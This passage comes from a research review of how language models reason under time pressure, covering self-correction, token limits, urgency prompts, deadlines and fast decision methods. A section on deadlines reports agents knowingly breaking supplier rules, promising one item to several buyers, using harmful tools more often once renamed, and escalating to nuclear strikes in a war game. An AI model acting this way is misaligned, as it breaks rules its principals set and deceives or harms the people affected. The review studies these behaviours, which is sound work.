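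*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that later solutions in a trace introduced errors more often than they corrected them. The study compared the first solution with later ones, using five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Among cases where the two were not both right, later solutions replaced a wrong result with a right one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and a right result with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time.

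This conflicts with the small net gains that Kang and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the studies count different things. Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the model's final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions, and a model may write a faulty second solution without adopting it. Leaving out the cases where both solutions were right also makes losses look more common than they are. But both studies found that models seldom correct a wrong first solution later in the same trace.

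### Asking the model to look again

Another way to study checking is to ask a model to do it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model rereads its own answer and revises it without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on several kinds of task. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. At the other extreme were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

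The table restates their counts as repair and loss rates. The Gemini row combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.

| | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
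| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT problems, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and lost very few right ones. On the exam, every model was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Their scores still rose slightly because most of their first answers were wrong. The four weaker models got at most 16.5% right at first. At that level, a model could be five times as likely to lose a right answer as to correct a wrong one without lowering its score. Such a gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of checking, although the rates at which these models lost right answers are based on few such answers.

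Across a broader set of reasoning tasks, self-correction also helped more on those that two language models had rated as easy to check. But it can become a habit of changing answers. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives one-word clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell.

Results on medical questions fall in between. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports modest gains on one set of questions and little or no benefit on two others. More rounds of reflection did not reliably help.

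Stronger models are not necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes research in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. Stav and colleagues likewise saw smaller gains for Gemini Pro, and suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning.

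Models seem to struggle mostly with finding errors. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier studies, and one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments partly supports it. They told Qwen3-8B that something was wrong by inserting a message into its trace. When the message appeared during the first solution, the model corrected the error 67% of the time. When it appeared during later solutions, the model mostly changed the wording and kept the faulty logic, or refused to change anything. A hint about an error therefore helps, but less once the model has built further work on the error.

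Training may help models correct their own mistakes. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports improvement after training models on selected critiques of their own work. The method gave limited gains in very small models and needs problems with known answers. The trained models may also become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

### Reflection on an open-ended task

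Most of these tasks have one correct answer, or at least an easy way to recognise one. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) gave eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a task with many possible answers and strict rules. The models had to write new trick questions of the kind psychologists use in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one well-known question from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not be copied from the existing test.

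Each model wrote four questions at a time. Automatic judges identified the failures, and the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the researchers kept every question that had passed and repeated only the failures.

In 85% of the failed second attempts, the new question broke the same kind of rule as the old one, while about 75% would be expected if the types of failure were random. Simply trying again worked about as well as following written instructions or a list of keywords. An explanation of the failure worked somewhat better on average, though not clearly better in most individual models. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from having another chance.

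In one trace, o4-mini considered a classic puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the puzzle was widely known but wrongly concluded that it was not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and submitted it. On the second attempt, it submitted the puzzle again with the same justification.

The result is limited because the judges were language models whose labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters, and because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the models had more help here than in intrinsic self-correction, since the researchers had told them which questions they had failed.

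### Re-reading, imagining and finding out

The lieutenant tested the harness by picturing his crew using it and seeing where the plan would fail, rather than by asking whether it was a good idea in general. The SAT task is the closest equivalent in these experiments, because a model can put its proposed values into the formula, check it part by part, and find exactly where they fail. Re-reading an answer to an expert-knowledge question provides no comparable test. If the answer came from a missing or mistaken fact, the same problem will probably affect the model's review of it.

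Mental simulation similarly cannot supply facts that a person doesn't have, as the lieutenant learned when the belt turned out to be too big.

Outside feedback can lead a person or a model to abandon a first answer. The captain at the apartment building gave up his first assessment because his crews reported that the fire had already passed their floors. A model that writes software can get similar feedback by running the code and reading the error message or test result. Weatherhead and colleagues note that many of the gains other researchers have credited to reflection depend on such outside feedback.

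More detailed feedback probably helps more. A failed test can show which input produced the wrong output, whereas the models that wrote trick questions were told only that a question had failed and had to work out why. Stav and colleagues tested re-reading alone, so their results don't show how much running code would add. They also point out that improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model could have found the error by itself.

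## Token limits, urgent wording and real deadlines

A language model can't sense time passing the way a fire commander can see a fire spreading, so time pressure has to come from one of three sources: a limit on how many tokens it writes, an instruction to hurry, or a deadline after which its answer is discarded. These don't always occur together. A model can reach a token limit it wasn't told about, or be told that time is short when no limit is enforced.

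If models answer by recognition, hurrying should make them only slightly less reliable on familiar problems, much as strong chess players seem to play almost as well in speed chess.

### Less room to reason

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting numbers or adding up a list. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, got 78.9% right and used about 380 tokens per answer. Its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, got 72.2% right with about 6,070 tokens. When the researchers limited it to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell to 53.5%. With the same limit, the accuracy of a third version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fell from 69.5% to 44.3%.

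Under a limit, a model can fail because its answer is wrong or because it has not finished. If a share $f$ of the answers are finished, and a share $a$ of those are right, then counting unfinished answers as failures gives

$$\text{accuracy} = f \times a$$

A limit can therefore halve accuracy without making any finished answer worse. (In Jo's car wash study, a token limit had the opposite effect and hid wrong recommendations by cutting them off.)

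With the limit in place, the Phi-4-reasoning answers averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so most of them must have run right up to it. More than half were still scored as correct. The scoring program looked for an answer in the requested format but could fall back on other parts of the text, such as the last line. It may therefore have found correct answers in unfinished traces where the model had solved the problem and was checking its work. Some of the failures were probably unfinished answers rather than mistakes.

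Long reasoning seems wasted on basic mathematics in the Phi results, but the Qwen results in the same study suggest that it helps. Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.7% with about 260 tokens, while the newer Qwen3-14B scored 86.5% with about 3,600. The two models differ in more than reasoning length, so the improvement may have other causes.

Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they reason. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort, and o3 scored 97% at every level. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 92% with reasoning switched off to 93%, then back to 92% with the largest budget. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so these results apply mainly to tasks the models already do well.

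Switching reasoning off hurt a newer model on a task that required weighing evidence. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions. The model received measurements of a sample and had to accept it, reject it or keep working on it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting scored 0. Without reasoning, the model's choices fell short of the best available choice by 0.268 points on average. With low-effort reasoning, the shortfall was 0.057 points. Medium and high effort produced no detectable further improvement.

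Most of the shortfall without reasoning arose because the model asked to keep working when it should have accepted the sample. The prompt gave the cutoff and the duration of each action but did not state that the decision was final, so the model had to work out that no time was left. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better than this model when neither reasoned first. Its shortfall was 0.062 without reasoning and 0.047 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

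Removing reasoning entirely may therefore matter much more than allowing only a little. On Hou and Tang's puzzles, models lost most of their valid answers without written reasoning, which also suggests that a model cannot skip the reasoning when a problem has to be worked out.

### Stopping a model partway

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped reasoning models at different points in their traces on mathematics and programming problems and made them answer. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. In most cases, accuracy rose gradually as the interruption came later. This is compatible with the sudden commitments that Scalena and colleagues found in single traces, because commitment happens at different times in different traces and average accuracy therefore rises smoothly.

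Stopping the reasoning early did not always save time. On hard problems, the final answer was then sometimes up to ten times as long as usual, because the model continued reasoning inside it. In mathematics, making the model give its result immediately in a fixed format shortened the answers but made them less accurate. In programming, this had little effect, because the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. Anyone who needs an answer quickly therefore has to limit the whole response, not just the reasoning trace.

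A fixed limit also applies whether or not an answer is ready. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that reads intermediate answers while the model reasons and stops it once one is acceptable. On 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and the number of right answers fell from 654 to 652. The system stopped 369 traces early, 25 of them at a wrong answer, and further reasoning would have corrected only two of those 25. Kang and colleagues likewise found that models rarely correct an answer once they have one.

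### When longer reasoning does harm

Phi-4-reasoning was less accurate than plain Phi-4 even without a tight limit. On one problem that asked for the mean of some numbers, Phi-4 added them and divided, using 198 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning wrote 2,891 tokens, got lost while checking its work, and gave a wrong answer.

Srivastava and colleagues also classified about 5,000 responses by hand. Most long traces contained repeated checks, contradictions or irrelevant exploration, and a few never stopped properly. In about 11%, the extra text broke the problem into useful steps. Asking for concise answers cut Phi-4-reasoning's token use by 63%, but accuracy fell too, so the model could not cut only the useless parts.

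*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for conditions in which longer reasoning makes answers worse. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The researchers then built new tasks to bring out the problem, and accuracy on some of them fell as reasoning grew longer. This shows that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but because the tasks were designed to produce that effect, the results provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

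Comparing one model's long and short traces can exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, because models tend to write more on problems they find hard, and they get more of those wrong anyway. Giving a model the same problems with different amounts of reasoning provides stronger evidence.

### Telling the model to hurry

A prompt can convey urgency without enforcing a token limit or deadline. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models 2,017 questions, each with and without an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the urgent sentence, average token use fell by 10.6% on commonsense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the two easier sets, no model's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point.

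The surprise was GPQA-Diamond, where the paper reports that five of the six models did better when told to hurry:

| Model | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, urgent prompt | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | −1.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | −7.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | −6.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | −0.8% |
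| QwQ-32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | −7.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, but its accuracy also rose slightly. The paper's figures for the model's change in accuracy and change in tokens seem to be swapped.

The paper reports improvements as relative changes, which makes them look larger than they are. The largest, 12.2%, is a rise of 4.2 percentage points. Half of the models improved by less than half a percentage point, which is less than one of the 198 questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may lead models to reason more efficiently and digress less. That doesn't explain the largest gain well, because the model that achieved it wrote almost as much as before. The safer conclusion is that mild urgency did no harm on these questions.

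Urgent messages can seriously reduce accuracy when they interrupt a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues also inserted messages such as "Please answer faster" into unfinished reasoning traces. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems, but it fell by up to 30% on competition mathematics and harder programming problems. Much of the loss came from what they call panic, in which the model ended its reasoning almost at once, using less than 1% of its remaining space after the message, and gave a wrong answer.

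Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after the message, but Magistral changed little. When the message came near the end of a trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they also reasoned about the request. Asking Qwen3-8B for very brief reasoning notes throughout increased its rate of panic. When the message came 30% of the way through a competition problem, the rate was 13.1% with brief notes and 3.8% without.

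The two studies may disagree partly because the request to hurry came at different times. A model that receives it with the question can use a shorter method from the start, whereas one that receives it halfway through may abandon a method before it produces an answer. The studies also used different models and problems, so this is only a guess.

### Right but too late

At 100 tokens a second, a model can write 1,000 tokens in ten seconds. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several versions of Qwen3-8B could solve mathematics problems within that limit. The prompt stated the limit, but models could exceed it. One version, trained only to give right answers, answered correctly 78.6% of the time, but correctly and within the limit only 28.4% of the time.

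In a thousand problems, this would mean 786 right answers, of which 284 would arrive within ten seconds and 502 would come too late. The average answer took 1,892 tokens, or about 19 seconds. The score on an ordinary test would be 78.6%, which includes the late answers.

It may seem reasonable to estimate a model's usefulness under a deadline by multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer. Barazandeh and colleagues show why this can fail. Let $t$ be the share that arrive in time, $v_{\text{on}}$ the average value of those answers and $v_{\text{late}}$ the average value the late ones would have had. Assuming that every answer is usable if it arrives in time, the multiplication overstates the value delivered by

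$$t(1-t)(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on}})$$

Suppose half the answers arrive in time and are worth 0.05 each, while the late ones would have been worth 0.35. The average value is 0.2, and multiplying it by the share that arrive in time gives an estimate of 0.1 per question. The true value is 0.025, because the answers that arrive in time are worth less than average.

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed this pattern in the laboratory task when Barazandeh and colleagues imposed a deadline of 2.1 seconds. The system rejected the sample if an answer came late. The model's on-time answers with reasoning were worth about 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while its late ones would have been worth about 0.25 points more. Answers with over 400 reasoning tokens would have gained 0.53 points on average, but none arrived in time. The model reasoned longest on the samples where reasoning helped most, so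 the deadline removed its best answers.

With that deadline, reasoning delivered less than half as much value as answering immediately. When the researchers repeated the test with 300 new cases, they confirmed that multiplying overstates the benefit of reasoning, but not that immediate answers are better overall. The researchers detected no effect of the deadline on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose immediate decisions were already good. The decisions were synthetic, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a real laboratory.

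How fast a model answers also depends on how busy its server is. In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server produced three times as much text in total, but it could generate only about 600 tokens per answer before the deadline, down from 1,500. A model that meets its deadlines when tested with few simultaneous requests may therefore miss nearly all of them when many people use it at once.

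### Whether models keep track of time

To adapt to a time limit, a model needs some idea of how long its text takes to generate. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing models two responses, telling them that the same model had written both at a constant speed, and asking which had taken longer. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time. In a harder version, the prompt gave each response's token count and timestamps, and the timestamps showed that the longer response had taken less time. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 94% of the time, but the other four did so only 13% to 49% of the time.

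The same researchers built a game called BombRush, in which a model moves across a grid to find a bomb before it explodes. Every 500 tokens of reasoning took five seconds off the countdown. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out, while Qwen-2.5-72B, which already wrote little, barely changed. This shows that some models shorten their reasoning when they can see the time left, but it doesn't show that they make good decisions under pressure.

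Models negotiate less successfully under a deadline when they aren't told how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, so four minutes allowed at most 600 words in total. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the prompt stated the limit once at the start, and in 32% when every message also gave the time left.

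The model was able to reach a deal, and did so 99% of the time when the limit was five messages instead of a clock. Under the clock, the two sides exchanged almost seven messages on average, so they had enough turns. Their offers were about equally good with and without reminders of the time left. The reminders mainly made each side much more likely to accept an offer.

A reminder to act with urgency, with no mention of how much time was left, worked even better than the countdown. A lack of information about the time was therefore probably not the model's only problem. It apparently also needed a cue to change its strategy. People often settle as a deadline approaches, but Sehgal and colleagues did not test human negotiators for comparison.

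Asking models to estimate the time for themselves had mixed results. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Limit stated once | Told the time left in every message | Told to estimate the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Stating the time left brought a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Several of the others almost never reached a deal with or without that information, so we can learn little from them about awareness of time.

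Reasoning could also use up the time. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations, whether or not it was told the time left. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and ran out of time after a few turns. It reached no deals when the prompt stated the limit once, and a deal in 3% of negotiations when every message gave the time left.

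### Timers and training

A model can also check the time if it has access to a clock. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool that reports elapsed time. They set the limit for each problem as a multiple of the time it normally took, and counted late answers as wrong. With three quarters of the normal time, a model that works at its usual pace will often be late, so it must adapt to succeed.

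The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, TimelyLM-8B, to work within such limits. They first trained it on example solutions that met their deadlines, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters according to the rewards its answers receive. Late answers received no reward, while correct answers that met the deadline received more if they used more of the allowed time, which discouraged the model from rushing.

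The table shows results for AIME competition problems and the easier MATH set, both with three quarters of the normal time:

| Model | AIME: in time | AIME: right and in time | MATH: in time | MATH: right and in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

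Without the special training, most failures were late answers rather than wrong ones. GPT-5.1 finished only a third of the MATH problems in time, but it got all of those right. It checked the timer on only 8% of the MATH problems.

TimelyLM-8B finished 23 percentage points more of the AIME problems in time than Qwen3-8B did, but it got only about 7 points more of them right. On MATH, it finished 8 points more in time and got 10 points more right. Training a model to finish sooner therefore helps most when the problems need little extra work, and on a hard problem the model may just give a wrong answer sooner.

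Li and colleagues got a larger improvement by rewarding a model only when its answer was both right and within a stated token budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this version of Qwen3-8B met both conditions 73.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the version trained only to be right. It averaged 421 tokens, or about four seconds at the speed in the earlier example. Its accuracy regardless of length was 76.5%, only about two percentage points below that of the version trained only to be right.

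This model also adjusted to the time available. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it wrote 1,409 on average and was slightly less successful than the version trained only to be right (78.4% compared with 79.5%), so the training helped only when time was short. The result suggests that much of a model's normal reasoning on these problems is habit. All the evidence comes from mathematics, where calculating the reward requires a known right answer.

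Speed can matter more than ability when a task needs many quick steps. Ma and colleagues had six Qwen3 models play text adventure games under time limits. In a game called Detective, when the game responded immediately and the models had 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model beat those with 14 and 32 billion parameters because it could make more moves. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond to each move, all the models made similar numbers of moves and the largest did best. The smallest models did badly at any speed because making more moves didn't help if the moves were poor.

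New information can also arrive while a model is working on a task. Li and colleagues simulated an office assistant that had to write a long document and deal with urgent emails. When it could see new emails only after finishing a part of the document, it missed the deadline for 53% of the emails. When each arriving email could interrupt the writing, it missed 31%. The captain at the apartment building could also receive new information during the operation, because his crews could report while it was under way.

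### Deadlines and rule-breaking

A deadline can also make a model more likely to break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of buying office supplies for a company. One regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for large purchases. When the prompt stated this requirement without added pressure, most of the models always complied. They broke the rule more often when an employee invoked a deadline, a tight budget or their own authority.

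The deadline gave the model a practical reason to break the rule, which is hard to separate from any effect of the urgent tone. The certified suppliers needed seven or eight days to deliver, while the others needed two or three, and the instructions told the model to care about delivery times. The violations were rarely hasty oversights, since across all the experiments the models mentioned the rule in 96% of the cases where they broke it.

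*BazaarBench* (2026) put models in a simulated second-hand marketplace. When the prompt added sales targets and deadlines, all five models tried more often to promise one item to several buyers, and total attempts rose from 71 to 107. Much of this increase came from the models agreeing more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457. Attempts per hundred deals rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6. The prompt added targets and deadlines together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

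Other tests of agents under pressure are even less specific about time. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), urgency was one of four kinds of pressure, alongside appeals to authority, appeals to empathy and obscure wording. Under combined pressure, the older model GPT-4o completed 96.8% of its tasks but followed the rules in only 38.5%. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents under operational pressure will use harmful tools. Renaming the tools raised o4-mini's use of them from 15.8% to 59.3%. This fits the recognition account better than a simple effect of pressure, because the model seems to have reacted more to a tool's name than to what the tool did.

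The most striking change came in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival national leaders in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

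With a deadline, GPT-5.2's typical peak on the game's escalation scale also rose from 175 to 900. On this scale, 125 marks the start of nuclear threats, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Claude's typical peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

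These results come from few games, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. Payne acknowledges that this prevents the deadlines' effect from being fully isolated. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think. A player about to lose on the last turn has a reason to gamble however long it can think, so the escalation is not evidence of hurried thinking.

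The games show how a familiar pattern can mislead when a deadline changes an opponent's incentives. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening stronger action than it took.

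## Making quick answers more reliable

Someone who needs good answers within seconds can change the prompt, read the answer from a single pass through the network, save long reasoning for selected questions, or add a check before anyone acts on the answer. These methods add from a fraction of a second to half a minute. Errors on questions that a model misrecognises are the hardest to guard against, because the usual warning signs, such as low confidence, are often missing.

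### Prompts modelled on expert decisions

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), Kopka and Feufel turned Klein's model into a prompt. They told the language model to check whether the situation matched a typical case, identify the usual decision, simulate it, and change it if it would not work. Another prompt followed data-frame theory, which describes how people interpret unfamiliar situations. With the default prompt, they asked only for an answer.

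Ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, gave advice on 45 real patients' descriptions of their symptoms, ten times with each prompt. Two doctors had agreed on the right advice for each case.

| Right advice | Cases | Default prompt | Recognition-primed prompt | Data-frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 2 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| See a doctor, not urgent | 30 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
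| Self-care | 13 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| All cases | 45 | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

The self-care cases account for the whole improvement. They make up 13 of the 45 cases, so a gain of 16.4 points on them adds about 4.7 points overall, slightly more than the actual overall gain of 4.3. With the default prompt, the models sent nearly everyone to a doctor, and the recognition-primed prompt made them less cautious. Less caution is useful only if the models don't also start missing emergencies, and two emergency cases are too few to show whether they do.

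The recognition-primed prompt also asked for a written analysis before the answer, which may explain part of the gain. Kopka and Feufel reply that reasoning models, which analyse a case anyway, also improved. But the five reasoning models gained only 2.7 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the five without reasoning. The paper reports a larger effect for reasoning models in odds ratios, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. The data-frame prompt did almost as well, so having some structured analysis may matter more than using Klein's particular account. Neither prompt made much difference to GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study.

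The study tests an instruction, so it doesn't show how models decide without one. It also doesn't show that a model that writes about simulating a decision has done anything like what the lieutenant did.

Kopka and Feufel mention the extra cost of the longer answers but give no response times. In Jo's February car wash experiment, the STAR template raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.9 seconds. Merely telling the model that it was an expert adviser raised the median to 7.6 seconds but produced no right answers, so a longer answer was not enough to get this question right.

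### Reading the answer from a single pass

A single-pass decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built one from an ordinary open model in four steps:

1. Write out the situation, the question and the labelled options, and end the prompt just before the label of the answer.
2. Run the network once and keep only the scores of the permitted labels.
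3. Separately, let the same model reason about the question twice, read the label probabilities at the end of each trace, and average them.
4. Train the model to give those averaged probabilities at step 2, without the reasoning.

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of option $y$ at step 2, computed from the scores in the usual way but only over the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of permitted options, and let $\bar{q}(y)$ be the averaged probability after reasoning. The training mainly reduces

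$$-\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \bar{q}(y) \log p(y)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The larger of the two models they built trained on 39,279 questions in this way, without an answer key.

On a test of 10,938 questions, Qwen3.8-27B answered 73.8% correctly without reasoning and 79.5% with it. The trained single-pass version scored 79.2% and typically answered in about 0.1 seconds. Duan and colleagues compare this to how human intuition grows out of practised deliberation.

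The training transferred the ability to weigh evidence much better than the ability to calculate. On two tests that need several steps of reasoning, it recovered at most a quarter of the gain from thinking. Jev, TypeSafe's hosted decision model, has a similar weakness. When Duan and colleagues gave it 100 divisions with results close to a rounding boundary, it chose the right whole number in 44% of cases and came within one of it in 97%.

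Small losses also add up over a long task. Duan and colleagues let Jev choose each next action for a customer service agent, while another model filled in the details. The median time per task fell from 267 to 161 seconds, but the success rate fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. The slowest tasks took even longer than before, because mistakes led to repeated attempts. The tasks averaged about 13.4 turns. If every turn added an independent chance $e$ of ruining the task, then

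$$(1-e)^{13.4} = \frac{66.1}{77.6}$$

and $e$ is only about 1.2%. Some failures came from the way the two systems were connected, so Jev's own choices may have been better than this.

Reordering the options can also change single-pass answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling changed about 5% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17% to 19% when there were twenty. The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer would change, averaging at least 93% even on a group of questions where shuffling changed more than a third of the answers.

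Their remedy, Runoff, queries the model about each option separately and keeps the best few (at least three). It then compares only those, in several orders, so that each appears once in every position. With 20 options and four finalists, the model reads $20 + 4^2 = 36$ options. Comparing all 20 in every position would require reading $20^2 = 400$. On one set of 20-option questions, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per question, compared with 308 for the full comparison.

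Shuffling no longer changed any answers from the two open models tested, but average accuracy hardly changed. On reasoning questions, Runoff did slightly worse than the full comparison because the right option was more often eliminated before the final.

### Deciding when to think longer

Thinking takes much longer than answering directly, so an operator may want to reserve it for questions that need it. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) found that a small Qwen model took about 0.15 seconds to answer directly and a median of 30 seconds to think. With a larger model, thinking raised accuracy from 52.3% to 87.5% on multi-step decisions, such as date arithmetic and chained rules, but added little on routine decisions.

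Their system answers directly if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise reasons before answering. They set the threshold on examples with known answers, using a statistical test meant to keep the error rate among direct answers below a target. With a target of 5%, the larger model answered 24.5% of 8,359 new decisions directly and got 3.9% of those wrong. A mid-sized model was never reliable enough to answer directly. The guarantee holds only for questions of the same kind as the examples, so it doesn't cover unusual requests.

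Another version also stopped each thought once its answer looked confident. It was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% for always thinking, and used 72% of the tokens. Deciding from the first answer's confidence alone saved less. To see why, suppose the quick answer is right with probability $q$ and the answer after thinking with probability $s$. Thinking then improves accuracy by

$$s - q$$

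Confidence is at best an estimate of $q$, but the gain from thinking also depends on $s$. A very unsure model gains only 0.05 from thinking if $q$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.45, while a fairly confident model gains 0.28 if $q$ is 0.7 and $s$ is 0.98.

The same problem may explain a result in *LEV* (2026), where the questions a small model was least confident about were passed to a larger one. This beat passing on random questions only when more than a seventh of all questions went to the larger model. Confidence-based routing did better in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers. It caught 1,459 of the 1,523 quick errors that slower reasoning would have fixed, and the other 64 were confident mistakes.

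A model's confidence may also reflect the kind of situation more than whether the particular answer is right. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested fast decision models in the video game Doom. One model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.89, but within a single kind of situation the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Its confidence was high for fights and doors, which it handled well, and low for exits, which it handled badly. Passing the least confident decisions to a reasoning model still raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points in a test without time pressure, but a fixed rule that sent every exit decision to the reasoning model might have achieved much of this gain.

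Misrecognised questions are harder to catch with a confidence threshold, because the cue that produces the wrong answer also makes the model confident in it. In Li and colleagues' distance experiment, Qwen3-8B's score for walking to a car wash 10 metres away was 5.0, a 99.3% preference for walking over driving, which would pass any reasonable threshold.

Agreement between parallel samples has the same weakness. Running several samples at once takes little extra time, but in *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo's separate study of Qwen3-8B, the model recommended driving in only one of 100 sampled runs without thinking. Two quick samples would almost never recommend different options, and a vote would only make the leading answer more likely to win. In an example from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), based on a story about a misplaced logbook, one model's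 short, wrong answer scored 1.000 for consistency when the researchers resampled its reasoning, while another model's longer, correct answer scored 0.535.

Models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing, and early stopping relies on this. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, used changes in confidence to decide when to stop and saved 25% to 50% of the tokens. They found that correct reasoning traces often reach a confident answer early. But *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports that traces that take a shortcut also tend to show high confidence early, while confidence rises more gradually in traces with sound reasoning. Early confidence can therefore mean that the question is easy or that the model has skipped the difficult part.

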